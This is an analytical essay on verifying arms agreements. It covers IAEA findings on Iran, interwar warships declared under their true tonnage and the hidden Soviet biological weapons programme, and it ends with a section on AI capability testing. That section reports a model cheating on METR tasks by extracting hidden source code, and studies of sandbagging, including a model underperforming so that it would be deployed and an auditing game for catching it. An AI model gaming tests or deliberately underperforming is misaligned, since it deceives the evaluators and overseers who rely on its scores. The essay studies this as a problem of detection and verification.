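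The governments that negotiated the deal cared more about limiting Iran's future enrichment than about getting it to admit what it had done in the past. The United States had made a similar choice with North Korea in 1994. In January 2016 Iran began to apply the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access, but for the next two years the agency did not pursue its old questions about weapons work.

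### The archive and the four sites

In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and removed a large archive on Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Israel revealed the archive in April, just over a week before President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, describe a crash weapons programme called the Amad Plan, which formally ended in 2003. According to them, the archive covers about fifteen major sites besides the four the IAEA later investigated, and it shows that Iran designed Fordow under the Amad Plan to make weapon-grade uranium. If so, Iran chose Fordow's purpose several years before the date it gave the IAEA for its decision to build the site.

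Israel, as Iran's enemy, had a motive to make the archive look as incriminating as possible, so the IAEA needed its own evidence. It matched ground-level photographs to satellite images, in one case using the shape of the mountains behind the buildings. Inspectors then visited three of the four sites in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of processed uranium at each. Iran had cleared the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, so thoroughly years earlier that the agency saw no point in taking samples.

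| Site | What the IAEA concluded | Iran's explanation | Clearance of the site | Inspectors' visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian, Tehran | Work on neutron sources for a bomb, using undeclared uranium metal, 2002–03 | No reportable material; the city needed the land for a road | December 2003 to March 2004 | June 2004 |
| Varamin | A pilot plant for processing uranium ore, 1999–2003 | Extraction of sodium sulphate | January to May 2004 | September 2020 |
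| "Marivan", near Abadeh | Explosive tests for a bomb design, 2003 | A former mine, later used to dispose of old munitions | July to December 2019; a bunker by January 2021 | August 2020 |
| Turquzabad, Tehran | A store for nuclear material or contaminated equipment, 2009–18 | Warehouses and scrap; saboteurs left the uranium | July 2018 to February 2019 | February 2019 |

On 31 May 2025, the agency judged that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme. It also judged that four of the explosions at Marivan had tested a full-scale hemispherical implosion system, the arrangement of explosives that compresses the core of a bomb. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's 2015 assessment that the work had not gone beyond studies and acquiring skills. The agency had no credible indication that Iran was running such a programme in 2025.

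Inspectors can find evidence at a known site even after a clean-up, as they did at Turquzabad. Israel's prime minister named the site at the United Nations in September 2018, and within weeks satellite images showed people scraping the ground. Inspectors who arrived in February 2019 still found uranium particles there with the same isotopic signature as the metal from the Tehran laboratory. But some of the containers may have left the site intact in 2018, and the agency does not know where they went.

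### Uranium missing from a sealed store

The signature also exposed a gap in Iran's accounts. The laboratory had made nearly all its metal from one imported batch of uranium, which contained a small, distinctive share of uranium-236. Waste from the experiments had stayed under IAEA seal since Iran declared it in 2003, but nobody could measure its uranium content accurately while it was solid. In 2022, at its conversion plant in Isfahan, Iran dissolved the waste and leftover metal in a tank that already held some ordinary uranium.

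If the uranium already in the tank contains no uranium-236, the share in the mixture shows how much came from the laboratory:

uranium from the laboratory = total uranium × (uranium-236 share in the tank ÷ uranium-236 share in the laboratory's uranium)

As a hypothetical example, suppose Iran had declared that the waste held 300 kg of uranium, and the tank afterwards held 300 kg. The two figures would match. But if the uranium-236 share in the tank was only nine-tenths of the share in the laboratory's uranium, 270 kg would have come from the laboratory. The other 30 kg would already have been in the tank, so the waste would have held 30 kg less than Iran had declared.

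The IAEA found a gap in Iran's uranium accounts that was too large to be measurement error. It inferred that Iran had had more uranium metal available for weapons work than the roughly 10 kg the agency had already traced to Lavisan-Shian. Iran cites the seals as proof that nothing went missing. The agency concludes that, because the seals ruled out later removal, the error must be in the 2003 declaration. Iran filed corrected accounts in February 2024 and withdrew them in October.

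### Iran's position

Iran answered in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The note says that Iran "did not and does not have any undeclared nuclear activities or materials". Iran argues that the Board closed the question of past work in 2015 and that the agency has reopened it using forged documents and photographs from Israel. It objects that Israel is outside the NPT and has sabotaged Iranian facilities and killed Iranian scientists. Iran adds that neither the NPT nor its safeguards agreement limits how far it may enrich uranium, and that the agency spent more than half of one part of its 2024 inspection budget in Iran without finding any diversion.

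Some of this is right. The agency concedes that enriching to 60 per cent under safeguards is not in itself a violation. It had also told the Board that its questions about Lavisan-Shian and Marivan were "no longer outstanding", but it meant only that it had run out of ways to pursue them. On the closed file, Grossi wrote to Iran in October 2026 that the recent resolutions concern possible undeclared material identified since the 2015 assessment.

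The claim of sabotage is weaker. When asked whether security cameras at Turquzabad had recorded anyone planting uranium, Iran said it had installed the cameras only after Israel named the site. The agency says photographs in Iranian media show the cameras there earlier, but Iran denies that such photographs exist. Planted particles also would not explain the satellite images or the uranium missing from the laboratory's accounts. Still, most of the agency's case for weapons tests rests on documents and photographs that outsiders cannot examine.

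### From a vote to a war

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's failure to explain the undeclared sites amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and later withdrew its staff for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

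Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on a procedure for restoring inspections. Later that month European governments brought UN sanctions back into force, and Iran stopped carrying out the agreement. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, when the Board passed another resolution. By January 2026 inspectors had returned to all 13 of Iran's undamaged declared facilities but to none of the three bombed sites, according to JNS's *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff over enriched uranium cannot go on indefinitely*.

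On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped for a second time. The heaviest fighting wound down in April. Trump and the Iranian president signed a memorandum on 17 June, according to a Persian text of the IAEA's latest report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). Under a final agreement, Iran would have settled what to do with its enriched uranium, partly by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over.

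The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action in the Council. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports an Iranian spokesman's statement that the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks could explain inspectors' lack of access since June 2025, but not the original finding, which came a day before the attacks began and concerned uranium traces that inspectors had been asking about for years.

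### The 440 kg

The agency estimates that just before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Bombs usually need about 90 per cent, but most of the effort goes into the early stages of enrichment. Producing one significant quantity at 90 per cent takes roughly 5,400 SWU from natural uranium, but only about 60 from uranium at 60 per cent if the operators are willing to waste some of the material. A hidden plant for this last step could therefore be small. At the rate that North Korean engineers claimed for their centrifuges in 2010, 200 machines could do it in about four weeks, not counting set-up time.

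The IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran might have for such a plant. It lost track of centrifuge production before the war, after Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

Until June 2025 the agency verified the enriched uranium itself in frequent visits, but now it has only an estimate. Grossi told AP in April 2026 that most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan, with about 200 kg in tunnels there (*Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Is Still at the Isfahan Site*, 2026). A satellite had photographed a truck with 18 containers going into a tunnel on 9 June 2025, four days before the first attack. In January 2026, JNS reported, Grossi warned that he would eventually have to admit he had no idea where the uranium was. In February the agency saw regular traffic at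 the tunnel entrances but could not tell what the vehicles were carrying.

In a report to the Board on 13 November 2026, the IAEA's director general wrote that the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the whereabouts of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are also unknown. Inspectors have lately visited only the Bushehr power station. None of this shows that Iran has diverted anything, and Iran has reason to fear that any locations it disclosed would be attacked.

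Iran's account may remain incomplete even after the dispute over access ends. If inspectors one day recovered 400 kg of the enriched uranium from the tunnels and rubble, the missing 41 kg or so would amount to about one significant quantity. Iran could say, perhaps truthfully, that the bombing had scattered it, and nobody could check. Iraq created a similar gap in 1991 by destroying equipment without witnesses, but in Iran's case foreign air forces did much of the destruction.

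### Why Iran hid sites

Albright and his co-authors believe Iran firmly intended to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. In their account, Iran continued its weapons effort after 2003 in a smaller and better-disguised form. It went on building Fordow in secret, kept equipment from the old programme for years, cleaned sites before inspectors arrived and then enriched uranium to a level for which they accept no civilian justification. Albright has followed Iran for decades, and Stricker works for a Washington think tank that has long campaigned for more pressure on Tehran, but their policy preferences do not make the evidence wrong. The records from Varamin fit their reading well, because the staff who dismantled the plant sorted its contents into essential and non-essential items and kept both.

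Even if Iran kept the option of building a weapon, it had not necessarily decided to build one. It accepted a 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment under the 2015 deal and stayed within the deal's main limits until a year after the United States left. The agency also said it knew of no current weapons programme, which counts against the strongest version of this view.

Others explain some of Iran's secrecy as protection. Iran told the IAEA in 2009 that it had built Fordow as a reserve site because of threats to attack its facilities. Malicious software, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, later destroyed centrifuges at Natanz, and explosions damaged the plant in 2020 and 2021. Inspections could also leak information. In November 2026 the United States offered 20 million dollars for information on Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that the money might tempt inspectors to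 spy. The IAEA, for its part, found that Iran had obtained some of the agency's confidential documents.

Fear of attack explains why Iran built Fordow inside a mountain better than it explains why Iran kept the plant secret, since the mountain gives some protection even when the location is known. It also does little to explain the earliest concealment. Implosion tests in 2003 would have violated the NPT's purpose wherever Iran held them, and declaring them would have meant admitting to weapons work. Iran cannot use the argument for the four sites, because it denies that it had anything to hide there.

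Iran's newest enrichment plant is the best case for keeping a site's location secret. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, in June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, believes that neither war touched it. The attackers destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other three enrichment plants, whose locations were public.

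### Starting without the whole past

The 2015 nuclear deal began without a full account of Iran's weapons work, but for some years it worked as its supporters intended. Inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh enriched uranium without knowing what had happened at Marivan in 2003. The deal broke down because the United States withdrew and Iran responded by exceeding its limits. Iran's nuclear archive gave Trump an argument for withdrawing, but he had promised to withdraw well before Israel revealed it.

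The omission caused problems later. While the deal was in force, containers from the old programme stood in a Tehran warehouse district, and inspectors had the legal power to ask for access but no reason to look there. When evidence turned up, the parties had no agreed way to handle it. Iran treated the closure of the file as a settlement, while the agency held that it ended only one inquiry and that Iran still had to declare all its nuclear material. An agreement that puts off questions about past nuclear work would be more durable if it specified how to handle old evidence that surfaces later, for example by letting a state correct its early declarations for a fixed period without punishment.

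A new agreement with Iran would face a harder problem, because the country's current stock of enriched uranium is now as uncertain as its past nuclear work. A government can cap enrichment while leaving old experiments unexplained, but capping the stockpile is hardly possible when ten bombs' worth of material may be in the tunnels, under rubble or somewhere else.

### Bombing what a state has declared

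A declaration gives an address, and an enemy can use it. Suppose a state values a plant at V and thinks that a rival will bomb it with probability a if the state declares it. If the state hides the plant, others will discover it with probability d, and the state will then suffer a loss L, which includes losing the plant. Leaving everything else aside, hiding is the cheaper course when

aV > dL

With invented values of V = 10, d = 0.3 and L = 12, the expected loss from discovery is 3.6. If the state puts the chance of an attack on a declared plant at one in ten, the expected loss from declaring is only 1, so it will declare. If after a war it puts the chance at one in two, that loss rises to 5 and it will hide the next plant. Using force against undeclared sites instead encourages the state to declare, because it raises L.

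Iraq offers some support for this. Israel bombed a declared reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, and Iraq's secret enrichment effort grew large in the following years. But Iraq may have wanted a bomb anyway, and the attack may only have changed how it pursued one. It is too early to know what other governments have concluded from Iran. They might decide that secrecy protects a plant, or that a programme that alarms neighbouring countries is not worth the risk. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, judged that efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and coerce it into giving up its programme had not so far succeeded.

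Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that normal inspections were impossible while the American president threatened its nuclear facilities. Grossi maintains that a state may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances, but he has offered to take account of Iran's security concerns and proposed gradual steps towards the inspectors' return. He cannot promise that the sites they visit will not be bombed. India and Pakistan have an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of them under it each January since 1992, although neither side inspects the other to check that its list is complete.

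## Outside the nuclear field: interwar warships and Soviet biological weapons

Between the two world wars, the main naval powers limited the size of their warships by treaty, without inspections. Several navies built ships heavier than they admitted, but the treaties still held back battleship building for more than a decade. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons, also without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built up the largest biological weapons programme any state is known to have had.

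### Weighing a warship

The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. The treaty also capped each navy's total battleship tonnage. Treaties signed in London in 1930 and 1936 extended and revised these limits, and Germany accepted similar ones in agreements with Britain in 1935 and 1937.

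Navies measure a ship's size by its displacement, the weight of water it displaces when afloat, which equals the ship's own weight. Displacement changes with every load of fuel or shells, so the treaties had to specify what a ship would carry when it was measured. The official text held by the National Library of New Zealand defines standard displacement as that of a complete ship with its crew, ammunition, food and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Leaving out fuel helped navies that had to cross oceans, which would otherwise have had to give up guns or armour to carry more of it. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, points out that no ship was ever in the condition this definition describes.

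Foreign observers therefore had to estimate a ship's standard displacement, using the relation

displacement = 1.025 × length × beam × draught × fullness

The measurements are in metres, the result is in tonnes, and 1.025 is the weight in tonnes of a cubic metre of seawater. Draught is how deep the ship sits, and fullness is the share of a box of that length, beam and draught that the hull fills. Anyone with a good photograph can work out the length and beam. But the draught depends on how much fuel is aboard, and the lower hull is visible only in dry dock. A navy could therefore publish a false draught and weight alongside the true length and beam.

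### What three navies declared

| Ship or class | Declared tons | Actual tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| *Mogami* class (Japan) | 8,500 | 9,500 as designed; about 11,200 after alterations | 12%; 32% |
| *Gorizia*, *Zara* class (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% |

The German figures are the most reliable because they come from the navy's own files. A memorandum of February 1938, reproduced in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938), compares what the navy was building with what it had told Britain. The length and beam given for *Bismarck* are the same in both cases, but the actual draught was 8.69 metres and the notified draught 7.90. The true figures imply a fullness of about 0.55 and the notified ones about 0.51. A slim enough hull could have had a fullness of 0.51, so the false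 draught made the false weight easier to believe.

Grand Admiral Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, admitted this violation at his trial in 1946. According to the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, he said that designers had added bulkheads to make the ships harder to sink, and that the navy had reported only the original design weight. The memorandum contradicts this explanation, because it also lists a 56,200-ton battleship that Germany had not yet begun, with 46,850, 45,000 and 43,000 tons as alternative figures to report. The navy was choosing a false weight before any changes during construction could have made the ship heavier.

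It also recorded one department's reason, which was that Germany should under no circumstances notify a larger tonnage than Britain, Russia or Japan would probably publish, so that nobody could hold Germany responsible for an arms race. When a British prosecutor asked Raeder why he had not simply told London that the ships had come out heavier, he replied, "I cannot tell you that today." When shown the passage, he said that it concerned a future date and that the navy had not wanted to seem to be increasing its offensive power.

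Japan had a different incentive. The 1930 treaty capped the total weight of each navy's cruisers, so declaring a lower weight per ship let a navy build more of them. A navy with 51,000 tons left under its cap, for example, could build six cruisers declared at 8,500 tons but only four at 11,200. But part of the *Mogami* class's excess was unintended. The designers had put too much weight high in the ships, which made them unstable, and the navy had to widen the hulls. Only the first 1,000 tons, the difference between the declared weight and the design weight, was clearly deliberate.

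The ships also had six-inch guns, which made them light cruisers under the treaty. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced the guns with eight-inch ones, a small case of breakout.

Even in wartime, American analysts were unsure how much these cruisers weighed. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an identification card, gives 8,500 tons as the official figure and 14,000 as an estimate, without stating whether the estimate includes fuel. The dimensions on the card fit the official figure. For a ship to weigh 14,000 tons at the listed draught of 14 feet 9 inches, its underwater hull would have to fill 88 percent of a box of the same length, beam and draught, as a barge's does. The analysts had probably stopped believing the declared weight but were still using a published draught that matched it.

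Britain learned of Italy's excess after an explosion of aviation fuel damaged the bow of the cruiser *Gorizia* off Spain in August 1936 and the ship put into Gibraltar for repairs. British dockyard workers and naval staff could see that it was well over the limit, according to the history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. They told their superiors, but Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden never raised it with Rome. The actual tonnage in the table comes from Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*. Neither source is strong, though both put the ship over the limit.

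### Why rivals kept quiet

Coe and Vaynman argue that the naval treaties could work without inspections because battleships are enormous and take years to build, usually in the open. In 1932 the British Admiralty thought inspectors were unnecessary for counting ships or measuring guns. It accepted that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage, but thought these were marginal because "large excess would be readily detected".

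An excess of a fifth proved small enough to go unchallenged. In 1935, on hearing the published weight of the *Mogami* class, the Royal Navy's chief designer remarked that the Japanese must be either building in cardboard or lying. But Britain did not protest against Germany's large battleships. According to the popular history site Weapons and Warfare, the British refused to believe that Germany meant *Bismarck* and its sister ship *Tirpitz* to fight on the open seas. Britain also wanted its agreement with Germany to last. The 1937 text allowed a party to exceed the 35,000-ton limit if another power did so, provided it gave notice. A proven accusation could therefore have led to larger battleships, which Britain was trying to avoid.

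Britain had its own reason for not wanting inspectors, who could have exposed its military weakness. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. This suggests that a state's refusal of inspection is a poor guide to its military strength.

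Germany had been under inspection after the First World War, and Coe and Vaynman report that Britain and France thought the system had worked. Raeder, however, recalled that when the inspectors left Kiel in 1925, one of them told his German hosts that they had not spoken a true word but had lied so cleverly that he was grateful to them, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946). Raeder said this in his own defence, to show that the inspectors had not taken the violations seriously.

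### How much the extra tons mattered

*Bismarck*'s extra 6,700 tons gave it protection that a ship within the limit could have had only by giving up guns or speed. But in June 1938 the powers still in the treaty system raised the limit to 45,000 tons, and *Bismarck* would have been legal at its true weight. Raeder also claimed that Germany had stayed within its total battleship quota until the war began, and the figures support this. Germany's four new battleships had a true total weight of 146,000 tons, and his lawyer calculated that Germany had 149,750 tons left in its quota.

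Together those four German ships were 24,000 tons heavier than declared. That is about 3 per cent of the 771,000 tons of battleships that, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States alone gave up under the Washington Treaty.

The treaties had larger problems than false weights. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that such agreements usually shift competition into areas they do not cover, and Coe and Vaynman agree that other kinds of arming continued while spending on large warships fell. Japan then left the system openly, walking out of the London talks on 15 January 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute recalls that hardly anyone was alarmed. Japan went on to build two battleships of more than 60,000 tons in great secrecy, and American intelligence long thought they were much smaller. The battleships were an undisclosed capability, but Japan was no longer required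 to declare them.

### A ban defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no numerical threshold like the 35,000-ton limit. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon, so an inspector who found the culture would still have to establish what it was for.

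The convention, which came into force in 1975, did not require declarations or create an inspectorate. A government that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet negotiators had long resisted inspection on their territory. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value, and was willing to accept a ban that nobody could verify.

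At about the time the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leadership decided to expand its biological weapons programme using the new science of genetic engineering. In 1973–74 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially belonged to the civilian microbiology industry. Military officers ran Biopreparat and the defence ministry set its main tasks, but it also made real vaccines and antibiotics. Ken Alibek, its deputy head from 1988, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people.

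Outsiders were told that the work was civilian biotechnology. Many employees who knew it was military believed it was for defence against an enemy's biological weapons, and far fewer knew of the plans to produce weapons. This limited the number of people who could reveal the secret, and it meant that a scientist who told a visitor that the institute did peaceful research might believe it.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

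An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The source was Compound 19, a military laboratory that belonged to the defence ministry, not to Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed hospital records.

The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and Moscow repeated its claim that contaminated meat had caused the anthrax outbreak. The claim was credible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region's livestock and people catch it from meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their evidence for it to American scientists. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had supported the ban on biological weapons, was among those who found it plausible.

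The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed Meselson's team to test the story in 1992 and 1993. The researchers interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been during the day in early April. Most cases lay in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. If meat had been the cause, the cases should have clustered where people bought or ate it. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the autopsies, and these showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria.

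The map established that anthrax had escaped from a military site, but not how much anthrax the site was making or whether the site was part of a larger programme. Outsiders had needed thirteen years to establish even the escape. American intelligence had been right about the cause but could not convince the scientists who doubted it.

### Defectors and visits

Western governments learned how large the programme was from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He explained that the civilian network was a cover for the programme. Britain and the United States raised this privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Soviet government agreed to an exchange of visits.

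In January 1991 a British and American team toured four Biopreparat sites. According to Alibek, staff had spent months cleaning laboratories, removing equipment and rehearsing answers. The visitors knew from Pasechnik what to look for and left convinced that the programme was offensive. But they had no document or sample that would have forced Moscow to admit it, and their hosts had a civilian or defensive explanation for nearly everything.

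Alibek joined the return visit to the United States that December. He had believed his superiors when they told him that the Americans were also cheating, but after seeing disused buildings there he decided that the Americans were not. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and in 1992 emigrated to the United States, where he gave a much fuller account than Pasechnik could. He had reasons to impress his new hosts, and some of his claims about weapons remain unconfirmed. The scale of the effort is better established, because independent Kazakhstan later let American officials into a huge former Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk.

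Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak and banned further offensive work. Members of the convention had been exchanging voluntary annual returns since 1987, and Russia used one to report a past offensive programme that Soviet returns had left out.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. The first visits, in 1993 and 1994, were to non-military sites. Russia insisted on equal treatment, so its teams visited Western pharmaceutical companies. They also chose a plant in Indiana that the US Army had built for biological weapons during the Second World War and that Pfizer had later used to make antibiotics. A suspicious visitor could find signs of a weapons programme there as well, although the United States no longer had one. The three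 governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. Outsiders have still not inspected Russia's main military biological institutes, and the US State Department maintains that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Attempts to add inspections

From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined violator and would put defence work and commercial secrets at risk. Supporters replied that a declaration would at least give inspectors something to check and make a cover story harder to maintain.

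An invented example shows the problem inspectors would have faced. Suppose a country has 1,000 plants able to grow large amounts of bacteria, and five of them make weapons. Inspectors find nine in ten of the weapons plants suspicious, but also one in ten of the others, because the equipment is the same. They will then flag about 104 plants, of which only four or five make weapons. To identify those, they would need to see production records and talk to staff, which is the access companies would object to most. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the technology is hard to distinguish and widely integrated.

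### Why the cheating differed in scale

A navy that declared a ship at 35,000 tons could get away with building it at 42,000 but probably not at 70,000, so it could gain only as much on each ship as observers would overlook. Its rivals could allow for that margin in their own plans. The biological convention set no numerical limit, and the Soviet programme could keep growing without becoming easier to recognise. A limit on AI training compute would be numerical, like the limit on tonnage.

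Soviet secrecy does not seem to explain the difference, because Nazi Germany and imperial Japan were secretive too, yet their warships exceeded the limits by no more than about a third while the limits bound them. The Soviet Union also behaved differently where others could see. In the same years it broadly kept to the limits on long-range missiles that American satellites could count. When it built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of a treaty on missile defences, the satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation six years later.

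Rivals did not always act on what they measured. Britain apparently had good evidence about *Gorizia* and did nothing with it, while the United States protested about Sverdlovsk with much less evidence. A few thousand extra tons on one cruiser were not worth a quarrel with Italy. The anthrax deaths suggested that the Soviet Union might be breaking the ban on biological weapons altogether, but the United States had no agreed way to find out.

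## AI capability tests when the tested party wants a low score

Just as the naval treaties limited the weight of ships, an agreement on AI might limit what a system can do. For example, it could ban any model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, and let inspectors test the models each party declares.

If a model completes the inspectors' tasks, it has the capability, provided it did the work and did not find the answers somewhere. A failure is harder to read. The model may be unable to do the tasks, the testers may have elicited its abilities badly, or the developer or the model may be sandbagging. Valid scores s₁ to sₙ from different tests of one skill therefore give only a lower bound on the capability C:

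C ≥ max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

A capability test can understate what a model can do, so its result is only a lower bound, which further tests can raise. This problem is usually manageable in commercial testing, because a developer that wants a high score will point out whatever held its model back. A developer subject to a capability limit would have a reason to withhold that information.

### One model, several scores

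Scores vary widely even when everyone wants them to be high. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals a player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own model, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six reasoning-effort settings, four of which are shown here.

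| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already run into this problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's low scores on the same test puzzled the company until it let the model keep its reasoning and condense long sessions, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9 per cent with the older model's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. OpenAI, which had a commercial reason to publicise a high score, used the 99.9 per cent in its launch announcement.

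The way testers score the results can matter as much as the harness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

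- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating (13 to 11,400 hours)
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding those attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. At 11.3 hours, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An arms-control inspector could not rely on such scores, because they would come from the party that wanted to look weak.

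### Understating a capability truthfully

If an agreement banned models that score above 70 per cent on a test like ARC-AGI-3, the owner of a model like Astra could truthfully declare 62.7 per cent. It could defend its choice of harness by noting that ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms. Likewise, under a 24-hour limit on time horizon, a state could declare 11.3 hours and cite METR's usual rule.

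An AI agreement could specify a test's harness, effort setting, tools and treatment of cheating, just as the naval treaties defined standard displacement. But people often find better ways of using a model after a test is written, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the agreement required only the result of the specified test, a state that found a way to get a higher score would not have to report it. Its declaration would still be correct, even though it had not disclosed the capability.

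Negotiators could instead require each party to report the best result it has obtained by any method. Withholding a better result would then be a violation, but inspectors would need the developer's internal test records to detect it. A party could also keep its best result low by never testing its model thoroughly.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Van der Weij and colleagues brought the word sandbagging into AI research in 2024. They showed that leading models could score badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while still scoring well on general ones. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), their work showed that "the model or its handlers" could influence the scores.

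In that experiment the researchers told the model to give wrong answers. In another well-known experiment, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model then did worse and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique that compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, stresses how much the experimenters had supplied in both cases. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), however, cites experiments from 2024 as evidence that some models scheme spontaneously, including by underperforming.

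The sceptics have good reason not to treat these experiments as proof that models sandbag on their own initiative. But a model that can sandbag when told to is already a problem for an inspector, since a government or company could give the instruction. More capable models may also be better at sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models that reasoned well and followed instructions closely were easier to make underperform.

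### An audit of five models

The most thorough public test of whether auditors can detect sandbagging comes from the UK AI Security Institute, with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a red team against a team of auditors, each with three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which scored below their ability on some tests. It could switch the underperformance off, which proved that these models still had the ability. It also gave some models harmless oddities, such as switching between languages, to confuse the auditors.

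The auditors did not know how many of the five models were sandbagging. They had the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and, for comparison, a weaker model they knew to be honest. They first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models further. They estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging.

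| Model | What it was | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
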